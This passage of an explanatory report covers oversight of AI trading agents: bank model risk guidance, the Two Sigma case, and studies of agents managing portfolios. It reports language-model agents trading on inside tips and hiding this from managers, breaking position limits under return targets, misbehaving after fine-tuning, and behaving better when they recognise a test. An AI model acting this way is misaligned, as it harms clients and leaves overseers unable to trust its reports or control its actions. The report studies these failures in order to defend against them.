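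The damage was small, partly through luck. Reconciliation processes, which matched the company's records with the exchange's, closed 30 positions in place of the normal stop-loss and profit rules. One agent's returns added up to a gain of 9.9 percentage points with those trades included and a loss of 4.7 without them. The failure of a safety control had improved the agent's record, and an investor looking only at returns would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

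The lapse also makes the 97.5% figure less reliable. When the engine resumed, it recorded outdated stop-losses at the prices the agents had originally set. If the market had already moved past those prices, some losses may have been larger than recorded.

Other limits failed as well. Each agent was supposed to hold no more than five positions at once, but one run of the agent that later performed best reached seven and stayed above the limit for 28 days. The paper says the controls enforced this limit, but a pre-trade limit would have rejected the sixth position. The log also contains 165 positions, about 6% of the total, in two cryptocurrencies that were not on the agents' declared list. The researchers keep these positions in their main results and do not count trading outside the list as a broken rule, though someone deciding which markets an agent may trade in probably would.

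All four authors work for Hygentra AI, which developed the agents, paid for the research and sells trading technology to investors and brokers. The company has an obvious interest in showing that its controls work. But Naja and colleagues disclosed the August lapse and published the trade log, so outsiders can repeat many of the tests.

RTS 6 would have required an investment firm to carry out a review before making such a change and to notify traders, compliance staff and risk managers. A technical safeguard would be more dependable. The engine could block new positions while its stop-loss function is off, just as a broker's system should block orders it cannot check against a limit. Hygentra's log also omits the size of about 89% of the positions, so outsiders cannot calculate how much money the agents had at risk while their stop-losses were off.

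## How banks approve, restrict or refuse a model

Hygentra's staff disabled a safety control by changing one setting during a move to new infrastructure. Large banks try to prevent such accidents through model risk management, the process by which a financial firm inventories, tests, approves, monitors and retires its models. In the United States this process developed around SR 11-7, a letter that the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued in April 2011. On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. The new guidance keeps most of the process but excludes generative AI and AI agents.

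### One model, from inventory to approval

A hypothetical national bank with $80 billion in assets holds back 10,000 payments a day on suspicion of fraud. Staff check each one, and most turn out to be legitimate. The payments team wants a machine-learned model to score the held payments and release those that look safe, without a person's approval. The average payment is $1,200, so the model would decide whether to release about $12 million a day.

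The team first enters the model in the inventory, a record of the models the bank is developing or using, because a bank cannot restrict a model it does not know it has. PYMNTS's *Exam Prep* points out that state examiners may ask for software and vendor lists even from a bank that reports no AI, because a supplier can add AI to an existing product in a routine update.

The bank then assigns a risk tier. Under SR 26-2, a model's importance depends on its purpose and its exposure, meaning how much business relies on its output. If both are minor, the bank may do little more than list the model and watch for changes in how people use it. The payments model ranks high because money sent to a fraudster is rarely recovered. The bank considers complexity, weak data and doubtful assumptions separately, as part of the model's inherent risk.

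The developers also document what the model is for, what data it was trained on, and where it performs badly. A precise statement of purpose largely defines the model's scope. Anyone can check whether a model is being used only for "releasing held payments of up to $5,000 between personal accounts", whereas almost any use would fit "reducing delays for customers".

Validators who did not build the model now examine it. They first check whether its design makes sense, and find that the developers labelled a past payment as fraudulent only if the customer complained, so the model has learned to treat unnoticed frauds as honest payments. The validators then run it on a year of payments that the developers never used. It would have released 9,000 payments a day, nine of them fraudulent. Accounts less than 90 days old made only 1,000 of those payments but five of the nine fraudulent ones. The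 validators also check how the team plans to monitor the model after launch. If the bank had bought the model from a supplier, the validators might have had to work without its code or training data, but the agencies still expect banks to validate models they buy.

These findings matter only if someone can insist on a change. The agencies call for effective challenge, critical review by people with relevant expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the "organizational standing and influence to effect any change". A validator whose bonus depends on the head of payments may understand the model well but still lack independence. An outside consultant may be independent, but the bank doesn't have to act on the consultant's findings.

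SR 26-2 lets each bank choose who makes the final decision on a model. Large banks often use a committee drawn from the business, risk, technology and compliance departments. For example, a committee might allow a model to release payments of up to $500 from accounts at least 90 days old. Staff would have to recheck 200 releases a day, and the bank would switch the model off if they found more than two frauds in a week.

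The approval covers only that use. If the team wants the model to release business payments averaging $40,000 a year later, one mistake would cost 80 times the old limit, even with the same code. The agencies advise further analysis and another review of the controls whenever a bank extends a model beyond its original use. The bank should also send the model back to the validators if the team retrains it or gives it new data, because they tested only the earlier version.

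### When the business and the validators disagree

The payments team may dispute the exclusion of new accounts, since new customers are the most likely to leave after a bad experience. By the validators' count, excluding those accounts prevents five frauds a day, worth about $2.2 million a year if staff catch them all. It also gives staff 1,000 more payments to check each day, which costs about $1.5 million a year at $4 each. On these figures the validators are right, unless the delays drive away new customers worth more than about $700,000 a year. Neither side has measured that loss, so the committee would benefit from asking for an estimate before it votes.

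If the two sides still cannot agree, they take the dispute to the committee, then to the chief risk officer and, if the risk is large enough, to the board of directors. The federal guidance does not prescribe these steps, so the bank's own policy has to determine whether the model runs during the dispute. The payments team has good reason to seek a quick decision if the model stays off, but if it is already running, the team gains from each week of delay, and a validator who has found a serious fault may wait months for someone to act on it.

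Conditional approval often settles the disagreement because it lets both sides test their claims. The committee could let the model release payments of up to $100 from new accounts for three months, then count the frauds and the customers who left. These conditions need a technical control to enforce them. If the $100 limit is only written in the committee's minutes, nothing stops the model from exceeding it, just as nothing stopped Knight's router from exceeding the firm's $2 million limit, which nobody had connected to it.

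A bank may want to use a model before validating it, for example if a wave of attacks doubles the number of held payments and customers cannot pay their rent. The agencies accept that an urgent business need can justify this, but they advise the bank to pay closer attention to the model's limitations, tell the people affected about them, and consider restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. A temporary exception can become permanent. Staff who renew a 30-day exception 12 times have run an unvalidated model for more than a year, and no single renewal will have looked like an important decision. A bank can make this harder by requiring a more senior person to sign each renewal.

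In 2011 the agencies told banks to bar a model with significant deficiencies, or allow it only under very tight constraints, until the deficiencies were fixed. If they were too severe to fix, the bank was to reject the model. SR 26-2 contains no such instruction.

A bank can also use a model without letting it make decisions. In the example, it could use the scores to sort the queue, so that staff reach the safest-looking payments first and customers wait less, while a person still releases every payment. This is often the best answer when the forecasts are good but errors are serious. Refusing a model outright also does harm, which is easy to overlook because the bank records every fraud that a model lets through but seldom records what customers lost by waiting.

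### What a clean pilot can prove

Suppose the committee asks for a pilot, and the model makes 3,000 decisions without releasing a fraudulent payment. If each decision fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, then the chance of no failures in *n* decisions is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that remains plausible is the one at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

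If a model makes 3,000 decisions without an error, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is 3/3,000, or one in 1,000. If the bank then let the model decide all 10,000 payments held each day, the model could still make ten mistakes a day.

| Clean decisions in the pilot | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows at 10,000 decisions a day |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 100 a day |
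| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 a day |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 a day |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 every ten days |

The bound means that if the true rate were above one in 1,000, fewer than 5% of such pilots would come out clean. It does not mean that the true rate has a 95% chance of being below one in 1,000. What the bank already knows also matters. On past data, the model released about one fraudulent payment in 2,000 from older accounts. A model with that failure rate has a 22% chance of making 3,000 decisions without a mistake, so a clean pilot would give little reason to think the model had improved.

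A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, or 16 failures a day in this example. If the developers fix the fault, the bank has a new model and should start counting again from zero.

An ordinary pilot is too small to rule out rare disasters. To show with 95% confidence that a model fails less than once in a given period, the bank needs a failure-free pilot with three times as many decisions as that period contains. At 10,000 decisions a day, ruling out more than one failure a year would take about 11 million decisions without a failure, or three years at full volume. A hard limit on payment size is a much cheaper protection. With a $500 limit, ten failures a day would cost the bank at most $5,000 a day.

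All of this assumes that the decisions are independent, but in finance they often are not. Fraudsters use the same trick on hundreds of accounts in a week. Suppose the 3,000 decisions came from 30 days, with 100 a day, and the correlation between the outcomes on any one day is 0.1. A standard approximation divides the sample size by 1 + (100 − 1) × 0.1, or 10.9. The pilot then provides about as much information as 275 independent decisions. The bound on the failure rate rises to about 1.1%, or 109 failures a day instead of ten.

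A trading agent has the same problem, because a thousand trades in one calm month are in some ways a single observation of a calm market. Copies of one language model also share its blind spots, so running 50 in parallel produces results 50 times faster but not 50 times as much evidence.

Besides independence between decisions, the formula assumes that the bank notices every failure, but customers may take weeks to report a fraud, and some never do. If the bank detects only half of the frauds, the bound doubles to 20 a day. The formula also assumes that future payments resemble those in the pilot. Fraudsters who discover that the model releases payments under $500 will start asking for $499. And some AI systems behave differently when they detect that they are being tested, so they may behave better in a pilot than they do later.

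A supplier's changes to a model can unintentionally invalidate the results of a bank's pilot. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) explains that a system's behaviour can change when someone updates the model or edits its prompts, so one round of validation may not be enough. A bank that buys a language model should therefore ask for advance notice of each update, or the right to stay on the version it tested.

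### What the agencies changed, and what they left out

Suppose the payments team later proposes to replace its model with a language-model agent. The agent would read a customer's messages, ask the reason for the payment, and release the money if it assessed the answer as credible. It would need its own approval, but SR 26-2 does not cover it. The agencies explain in a footnote that generative and agentic AI models "are novel and rapidly evolving" and are therefore "not within the scope of this guidance."

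The next sentence adds that a bank's "risk management and governance practices" should guide its choice of "appropriate governance and controls for any tools, processes ..." A bank must still decide how to control the agent, but the agencies do not say how. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the guidance, repeats the exclusion but omits this sentence, so a banker who read only the bulletin would miss the reminder.

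The agencies made other changes too:

| | SR 11-7, April 2011 | SR 26-2, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a model | Quantitative methods that turn data into estimates | Only complex ones; simple arithmetic and many rule-based programs do not count |
| Who should validate it | Generally, people with no stake in the result | The rigour of the review matters more than where the reviewers sit |
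| How often to review it | At least once a year | Depends on the model |
| Role of the bank's board | Helps set the framework | Not mentioned |
| Which banks | All, in proportion to their size and complexity | Mostly those with more than $30 billion in assets |
| Result of not following it | Supervisors could criticise the bank | No supervisory criticism for that alone |
| Generative AI and agents | Not mentioned | Excluded |

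According to the OCC (2026), the revision is part of an effort to reduce unnecessary burden and match supervision to risk. That is reasonable for a small bank with a few simple models. But the narrower definition also leaves out software that can do great damage. Knight's router, for example, would probably not count as a model under SR 26-2, because it followed fixed rules with little or no statistical theory behind them.

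SR 11-7 always had more force than the word "guidance" suggests. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) recalls that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, considered it effectively a rule. Regulators have now said plainly that SR 26-2 sets no enforceable standards.

The imaginary bank can lawfully deploy its agent without following SR 26-2, but it still has binding duties and is responsible for the result. Regulators can act against violations of law and against "unsafe or unsound practices" resulting from poor model risk management. A lender must give a rejected applicant the reasons that the law requires, whether or not an AI system made the decision. If the bank's agent tells a customer the wrong fee, consumer protection law applies just as it would to an employee's mistake.

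### A gap in oversight or sensible restraint

The exclusion looks like a gap because it removes guidance where banks have the least experience. Validators have decades of practice with credit scores and price forecasts, but much less with systems that can give different answers to the same question or choose their own sequence of actions. American Banker describes the guidance as leaving bankers to sort out for themselves many concerns about AI, especially agents.

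The exclusion may also weaken validators inside the bank. Under the old guidance, a validator who wanted to delay a launch could warn that examiners might criticise the bank, which mattered to executives who had no interest in statistics. SR 26-2 still calls for validators to have the standing to force a change, but they now have less to threaten with, even over conventional models. This may make little difference at a bank with a strong risk department, but it could matter a great deal at one where the head of payments usually wins disputes with validators.

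Supporters of the change can answer that a poor rule would be worse than none. Conventional validation suits a model with fixed inputs and measurable error. Banks that applied it to agents might produce long documents with little information about what the agents could do. Detailed requirements could also be out of date within a year, and would burden smaller banks most. The American Bankers Association, which represents the industry, welcomed the new guidance.

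Supervisors were still examining banks' use of AI. CNA's *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, a Reuters report of 12 June 2026, describes examiners asking banks about their AI suppliers, customer data and kill switches. Reuters' sources said that the agencies were relying on existing frameworks, including model risk management. However, the agencies had excluded the newest systems from the model risk management framework two months earlier.

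In April the three agencies also promised to issue "in the near future" a request for information on model risk and banks' use of AI, including agents. Such a request invites comments and imposes no rules. The agencies were still only planning it in June, and they do not seem to have issued it by the end of November 2026. The FDIC published a separate request late in the year about examinations of banks' information technology. FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* reports that the FDIC mentions agentic AI in that request and asks how examiners can tell unsafe adoption from properly controlled experiments.

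The OCC was the first to act on agents, issuing a framework for its examiners on 4 November. The framework covers "super intelligence", the federal government's new name for artificial intelligence. Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) calls it the first AI-specific framework from a federal bank regulator. The OCC prepared the framework partly with AI, according to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026).

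The OCC's framework ranks systems mainly by the consequences of failure, whereas the first test under SR 26-2 is whether a system is complex enough to be a model. The OCC notes that a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. Its illustrative four-tier scheme takes into account how reversible an action is, how much autonomy the system has, and what it is allowed to do. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) lists systems that release fraud holds among the uses that may attract closer attention. The imaginary bank's agent would be such a system.

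The OCC recognises that an agent can do harm even when every component works normally. It suggests safeguards such as rate limits, restricted permissions, and a way to suspend the agent. If a bank relies on human approval, the reviewer needs the knowledge, time and authority to say no, as National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”* (2026) explains.

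This only partly closes the gap. The framework guides the OCC's own examiners, so it does not cover banks that only the Federal Reserve or the FDIC supervises. It creates no new requirements, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. The agencies' restraint was defensible in April, when they could say that they were about to collect evidence. It became harder to defend as months passed without the promised request and banks kept deploying agents. The most useful next step would be for the agencies to ask banks which agents can move money, within what limits, and how often staff have had to stop them. Regulators need that information to write good rules for these systems.

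### Two Sigma's unlocked parameters

Approval gives little protection if someone can change the model afterwards. Two Sigma, the New York investment firm that settled SEC charges in January 2025, approved models before using them to trade for clients, but the approval did not protect their parameters, the stored numbers that determine how a model turns data into a forecast. As an investment adviser, Two Sigma was subject to securities law and its duties to clients rather than the bank guidance, but any bank could have the same weakness.

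According to the SEC's January 2025 order, employees at Two Sigma had recognised the weakness by March 2019, but the firm did not address it until August 2023. Some employees thought the problem worth raising, but those who could fix it evidently did not treat it as urgent. The models kept trading in the meantime, so the delay had the same effect as deciding to accept the risk, except that nobody had to defend that decision. A bank can guard against this by giving each serious finding an owner and a deadline, and by automatically restricting the model if the owner misses the deadline.

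During those years, one researcher, Jian Wu, took advantage of the weakness. The SEC sued him in September 2025. Its *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025) accuses him of secretly changing at least 14 models between November 2021 and August 2023. That is less than two years, while CFA Institute gives nearly four. Wu had told the firm that his models produced unique forecasts, but the SEC alleges that his changes made them largely copy the forecasts of other Two Sigma models.

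Copying a model the firm already trusts can still add risk, because a firm that thinks it has two separate forecasts will put money behind both. Suppose each forecast supports a position that typically gains or loses $10 million a month. If the two forecasts are unrelated, their gains and losses partly cancel, and the combined position typically moves by about $14 million. If one secretly copies the other, the combined position moves by $20 million. The firm is then taking about 40% more risk than it believes, even though each model looks normal on its own. Regulators ask banks in SR 26-2 to assess models together as well as one at a time for much the same reason.

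The SEC says Wu's changes caused Two Sigma to trade in amounts, concentrations and frequencies that it had not intended. Some clients suffered at least $165 million in harm, which the firm repaid. Two Sigma's two advisory companies also paid penalties of $45 million each under the January settlement, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

Federal prosecutors brought criminal charges on the same day as the SEC's lawsuit. In *Quant At Investment Management Firm Charged With Securities And Wire Fraud*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges that Wu also tested his models on data that misrepresented how they would perform after approval. If so, the deception began before the firm approved them, and locking the parameters afterwards would have stopped only part of it. Prosecutors say the scheme inflated his pay for one year to about $23 million. When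 the firm discovered the scheme, he allegedly made further changes to hide the earlier ones. Two Sigma fired him in 2024. He faces one count each of wire fraud, securities fraud and money laundering. When prosecutors announced the indictment, he was a fugitive and no court had tested the allegations.

Simple controls would have made such a scheme much harder. The firm could have required a second person to approve each parameter change, and kept a log that modelers could not edit. It could also have run a sealed copy of each approved model on the same data as the live version. The two forecasts should match unless someone has changed the live version. The validators would have had to choose the test data themselves to catch misleading tests. A firm can use these controls without suspecting a particular colleague, which helps when its researchers are highly paid and hard to replace.

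The SEC also found that Two Sigma had violated a whistleblower protection rule by requiring departing employees to state in their separation agreements that they had not filed a complaint with any government agency. An employee who had already reported a problem to the SEC would have had to lie or risk losing whatever the agreement offered. Such terms matter for model approval because a validator whose objections have been rejected inside the firm may have no option left except to go to a regulator.

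## Experiments on whether trading agents obey the rules

Prosecutors allege that Jian Wu altered Two Sigma's models and hid the changes. But a language-model agent can break a rule and hide it without anyone changing its code. Since 2023, researchers have measured how often this happens by having models manage imaginary portfolios and giving them a reason to cheat.

### The inside tip

In 2023 Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, had OpenAI's GPT-4 act as an agent managing a portfolio for an imaginary firm. It could analyse the market, trade and send messages through simulated tools, and it was under pressure to perform. A simulated colleague then told it about an unannounced merger. Trading on such information is insider trading, which is illegal. The model had to decide whether to buy, then explain its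 decision to its manager.

The researchers found that GPT-4 would buy the shares and then leave the tip out of its report, although nobody had told it to lie. They also varied the agent's standing instructions, from encouraging profit to strongly discouraging such trades. Shkolnikov (2026) notes in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* that changing the instructions substantially changed how often GPT-4 made the illegal trade, even though the tip and the pressure stayed the same.

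*When Agents Collude* (Onyame, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reran the scenario on seven newer models from the Llama, Gemma and DeepSeek families, all open-weight models that anyone can download and run. Each model was tested 100 times under every combination of four sets of instructions and five kinds of pressure, for a total of 14,000 single-agent runs. Public information supported holding the share, so the tip was the main reason to buy. If the agent's report hid the tip, the manager asked directly whether the agent had known about the merger.

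The agent traded on the tip in about 35 of every 100 runs. In 32 of those 35, its report hid or misrepresented the reason for the trade, and in 31 it kept up the deception when the manager asked. A manager who relied on the agent's account would have learned the truth about only four or so of the 35 illegal trades.

These averages combine very different conditions, including instructions that openly permitted deception. The results below come from the runs with the harshest pressure, in which missing a target could lead to layoffs, the firm's closure and the agent's deletion. The percentages are shares of all runs.

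| Instructions | One agent: traded on the tip | One agent: hid it even when asked | Team: traded on the tip | Team: hid it even when asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obey the law and do not deceive | 10% | 9% | 91% | 80% |
| Manage the portfolio competently | 32% | 28% | 97% | 87% |
| Put returns and the firm's survival first | 46% | 40% | 98% | 92% |
| Maximise the objective, even by deception | 77% | 68% | 96% | 87% |

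Telling a single agent to obey the law made a large difference, but 10% is still a high rate for a crime. If an agent under this much pressure came across one inside tip a month and traded on each with a probability of 10%, independently of the others, the chance of at least one illegal trade in a year would be 72%.

Single agents were tested under five pressures. Averaged over all the instructions, they traded on the tip in 42% of runs when threatened with closure, 45% when the scenario described detection as unlikely, and 22% when it described close monitoring by regulators. In another version, the agent had already rejected the tip on legal and ethical grounds, but it still traded in 33% of runs when making its final decision. An agent's earlier refusal is therefore weak evidence of what it will do.

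Each team had one agent that gathered information, a second that recommended a strategy, and a third that made the trade and reported to the manager. Across all conditions, teams traded on the tip in 68% of runs, about twice as often as single agents. Part of the difference may come from the first agent's job description, which included passing on relevant private information. Another agent had usually turned the tip into an ordinary-looking recommendation before the third agent had to decide. Many published trading systems divide the work this way, and a firm that tests each agent separately could miss the problem.

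An earlier test gave a milder result. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) built 149 prompts from the Apollo material and gave them to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The model refused most of them and made the trade in a minority. Refusals included any answer that neither made nor identified the trade, so some may have been irrelevant answers. The researchers describe their findings as preliminary, but the contrast with the 2026 results suggests that the wording of a scenario can matter as much as the choice of model.

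These studies cannot establish a trend from GPT-4 to the present, because the models, instructions and pressures all changed at once. The single-agent rate ranged from 15% to 60% across the seven models that Onyame and colleagues tested. None of these re-runs included a leading closed model, the kind a large bank would probably buy. They do show that the behaviour did not end with GPT-4, so a firm cannot assume that a newer model is free of it.

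### Breaking a limit without being asked

Nearly all trading agents will have a target and a set of limits, while few will ever receive a tip about a merger. In *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm*, Ling, Han and Wang (2026) tested what happens when the target conflicts with the limits. They gave eight models 828 tasks in portfolio management, market making, financial advice and lending, hiring, and selling through an online platform. The agents acted through tools, and the researchers mostly scored these actions, such as the size of a trade.

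All eight models broke some rules. GLM-5 broke a rule in 8.5% of the actions it took, GPT-5.4 in 10.7%, and Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, in 40.6%. The other five fell between 24% and 29%. These figures exclude cases in which the agent took no action.

The researchers compared three sources of pressure. Either the user asked the agent to break a rule, a manager or client pushed for it, or the agent had only a performance goal. All eight models refused every time a user asked outright for a position above the portfolio limit. But with only a return target, two of them exceeded the limit in more than 90% of their actions, and two more in over 30%. A bank that tests an agent by asking it to break the rules could therefore approve one that regularly breaks them without being asked.

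The benchmark also covers deception for commercial gain. In one example, a platform agent advertises a meal for two at 61.90 yuan and leaves out the service fee and commission. Across all five settings, models broke the rules on honesty in 7% to 28% of actions. Violations included hidden fees, omitted disclosures and false statements. The true rates may be somewhat higher, because another language model judged the subtler cases, and people who checked a sample of its verdicts found that it tended to miss misleading understatements.

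Ling and colleagues then ran some agents for 30 periods with a memory of earlier ones. They raised the target after every ten periods and ran a second copy of each agent whose target stayed the same. The copies with a fixed target never exceeded their portfolio limits. The others did so as soon as the target rose beyond what a lawful trade could achieve:

| Model | Rule-breaking in one-off portfolio tasks | Over the limit, periods 1–10 | Periods 11–20 | Periods 21–30 |
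|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.3% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| GLM-5 | 0.3% | 0% | 90% | 100% |
| Qwen3-Max | 6.6% | 0% | 100% | 60% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 8.0% | 0% | 20% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 8.3% | 0% | 90% | 77% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15.3% | 0% | 100% | 97% |
| o3-mini | 16.3% | 0% | 100% | 93% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.2% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

GPT-5.4 and GLM-5 had almost perfect records in the one-off tasks, but exceeded the limit in nearly every action once the target became impossible to meet lawfully. All eight models would have passed a ten-period pilot. Most went from full compliance to a violation rate of 90% or more in a single step, so there was no gradual rise to serve as a warning.

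Whether a model obeyed one rule was also a poor predictor of whether it obeyed another. In a hiring task, the final cost target implied a monthly wage of 2,200 yuan, below the legal minimum of 2,320. GPT-5.4, GLM-5 and Gemini-2.5-Flash never paid less than the minimum. The other five models paid less in 47% to 100% of their actions in the last ten periods.

### Training on bad financial advice

Many firms adapt a general model to their business by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. Turner, Soligo and colleagues showed in 2025 that fine-tuning on risky financial advice can make a model give harmful answers to questions unrelated to finance, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment.

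The training examples need not look malicious. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes 6,000 pairs of financial questions and answers. The answers suggest investing emergency savings in volatile assets, borrowing to speculate, or putting most of one's savings into a single risky opportunity. Half of the questions include a statement that the customer is willing to take large risks for higher returns. The first stage of training used only 3,000 examples.

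*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a model on one subject can lead to misaligned answers on others. The researchers fine-tuned separate versions of a model on medicine, finance and sport, then asked each version 168 questions from outside its own subject, eight times each. The finance version gave 464 misaligned answers out of 1,344 (34.5%), compared with about 27% for the medicine and sport versions.

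The researchers also measured which answer each version favoured in pairs containing one harmful and one acceptable answer. The finance version had shifted towards the harmful answer, compared with the original model, in all 50 main pairs and in nine of ten further pairs. The medical version had written the harmful answers, so training in the two fields seems to have changed the model in similar ways. But the researchers had selected the 50 pairs from the medical version's output, which makes them a less demanding test than pairs chosen at random.

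A wealth manager might fine-tune a model on 50,000 of its advisers' old e-mails. The effect would probably be weaker than in the experiment, where every training answer was bad, because most of the e-mails would contain sensible advice. The firm could still have a problem if one branch had spent years selling unsuitable products. A filter for abusive or criminal language would miss that branch's e-mails, so someone who knows the business would have to read a sample.

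Standard validation could miss the damage too, because validators would naturally test a financial model on financial questions, and it might do well on those. They should also ask it unrelated questions before and after the fine-tuning, and compare the answers.

Fine-tuning can also make a model more honest. Onyame and colleagues trained their seven models on general examples of honest behaviour, none of which involved insider trading. They then had each model write its own answers and nudged its choice of words towards that of a smaller model already trained for honesty. The share of runs in which agents traded on the tip and kept hiding it fell from 31% to 6% for single agents and from 62% to 15% for teams. Some training examples taught models to admit earlier dishonesty, which is similar to what the manager's follow-up question calls for, so the improvement is less surprising.

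In the paper's most impressive result, training cut the share of teams that traded on the tip from 80% to 3%. Those teams were threatened with closure and told to obey the law. When teams under the same threat were told to put returns and the firm's survival first, 62% still traded on the tip after training. Those instructions look more like a commercial mandate, so a firm should ask which instructions a supplier used before it relies on a claim that training has made a model honest.

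### Controls missing from published designs

If training cannot guarantee good behaviour, a firm needs controls outside the model. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) looked for such controls in 15 trading agents from the academic literature and examined the code of the seven whose designers had released it.

None of the 15 papers describes a way to halt trading without first waiting for the language model to respond. Even a ten-second delay can be harmful, since Knight's router added about $25 million to its positions in that time. An attacker who controls the model could also stop it from ordering a halt. None of the papers describes an agent that both checks the source of a news item and looks for confirmation elsewhere before acting on it.

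None of the seven code releases enforces a stop-loss or a position limit outside the language model. Two let the model write programs and run them on the host computer without isolating them from the rest of the system. Four lack a component that their own paper or documentation describes, and in one of these the missing component is the agent that manages risk.

Wang and Saxena also tested what an attacker could achieve with false news. They gave three recent models a position in a share and then a single fake headline, and all three sold everything. The models also sold everything when given the fake press release that wiped $2.2 billion off the value of Emulex, an American technology company, in 16 minutes in 2000. In a simulated market with 400 such agents, one fake headline caused a crash in every run. Adding automatic halts and hard loss limits outside the models prevented the crash.

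The designers of these systems could fairly object that they built research prototypes. None of the seven code releases can send an order to a market, and a broker that connected one would have to add its own pre-trade limits. The ratings also involve judgement. Wang and Saxena's ratings differed from a language model's on 53% of the individual scores. But the code plainly lacks a stop-loss, and people do copy these designs. The most popular has more than 100,000 stars on GitHub, where programmers share code.

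In the same literature, 33 of the 80 closed-loop trading studies that Xia and colleagues reviewed did not report how the system's orders would be carried out. A firm that adopts a published design therefore has to work out its real trading costs and its safety controls for itself.

Some banks have the same gap. Wang and Saxena cite a survey by Wolters Kluwer, a supplier of compliance software, in which 72% of US banks lacked kill switches for AI models or procedures for reporting the models' failures.

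### Do the results apply to a real trading desk?

Sceptics can object that the insider-trading scenario is contrived, since Sally's tip arrives when the firm most needs a profit and Alpha has no compliance officer to consult. Real agents will seldom face such a situation, so a rate of 35% in the simulation does not mean that 35% of real tips would lead to illegal trades. The comparisons between conditions are more useful than the rates. Agents behaved worse when their instructions stressed profit and better when they expected monitoring, and a firm can act on both findings without knowing exactly how often its own agents would trade illegally.

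Shkolnikov's deeper objection is that the researchers supplied Alpha's role, goal and temptation, so the model may simply have continued a story about a dishonest trader. A program could flip one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time it would trade and deny doing so, although it would have no aim and no idea what its manager believes.

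The agents in the 2026 study hid about 91% of their illegal trades, compared with the 50% expected if they had chosen with equal odds. But a random choice weighted towards hiding could produce the same rate, so the rate alone cannot show why a model hides a trade. Shkolnikov therefore varied whether the manager, Amy, had already seen Sally's message or had only Alpha's report. Two open-weight models favoured concealment more strongly when Amy had not seen the message, Gemma 4 by 33 percentage points and Qwen 3.6 by 13. The size of the effect depended heavily on how Shkolnikov worded the question, and for one wording it nearly vanished in Qwen. These results come from one independent researcher testing two models, and they need to be replicated.

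If the finding holds, it matters more to a firm than whether the agent was role-playing. An agent's report would be least reliable when the manager has no other source of information and so needs the report most. A real mandate also gives the agent a role and a goal, and a client loses the same amount to an illegal trade whether the agent had a goal of its own or was playing a part that its instructions suggested.

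Some false reports have a simpler cause, which is that language models usually choose each word partly at random. Shkolnikov found that this could produce a false answer even when the model rated the true one as more likely. A firm can remove this source of error by making the model always choose its highest-rated answer when it reports on its trades, but this would not help if the model rates the false answer higher.

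A third objection is that the incentives are weak, because a model does not keep the profits and cannot be sent to prison. Shkolnikov's results give this some support. Telling the agent to maximise returns increased concealment even when concealment would lose money, though by less than when it was profitable. The models seem to have responded to the idea of a profit-seeking trader as well as to the profit itself. That comparison was exploratory, and the checks on whether the models had understood the payoffs did not meet the required standard.

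The weak effect of incentives is not very reassuring, however. If an agent's behaviour does not closely follow its rewards, a firm cannot count on a penalty in the instructions to deter it the way the threat of dismissal deters a human trader. In the experiments by Ling and colleagues, an ordinary return target was also enough to make agents break the rules, without any bribe or threat.

### When a model recognises the test

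Experiments may also make a model look safer than it is, because the model may behave better when it recognises a test. If a model recognises eight tests out of ten and obeys the rules in all of those, but breaks them 10% of the time when it does not recognise a test, its measured rate of rule-breaking will be 2%. The rate on a real trading desk, where there is no test to recognise, will be 10%.

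More tests of the same kind do not help, because they only measure the 2% rate more precisely. The same problem undermines the calculation validators use to judge a clean pilot.

The experiments could also overstate rule-breaking, because a model that recognises a scenario as fiction may break a rule on the grounds that nobody can get hurt. In one version, Shkolnikov told the models that Alpha and its portfolio were fictional and that their own performance would receive a separate score. The score shifted Gemma's answers by 6 points and Qwen's by 11, while Alpha's gains shifted them by 1 and 3. These results are also exploratory, but they suggest that a model in an obvious experiment responds partly to what it expects the experimenter to reward.

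A firm can make its tests harder for an agent to recognise by using live prices and real internal messages while blocking the agent's orders from reaching the market. It can plant an invented tip among the messages and see whether the agent tries to trade on it. Compliance staff would need to know about the exercise so that nobody mistakes the tip for real information. If the agent breaks the rules more often in these hidden tests than in open ones, the firm should base its deployment decision on the hidden tests.

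### What a deployer can conclude at each scope

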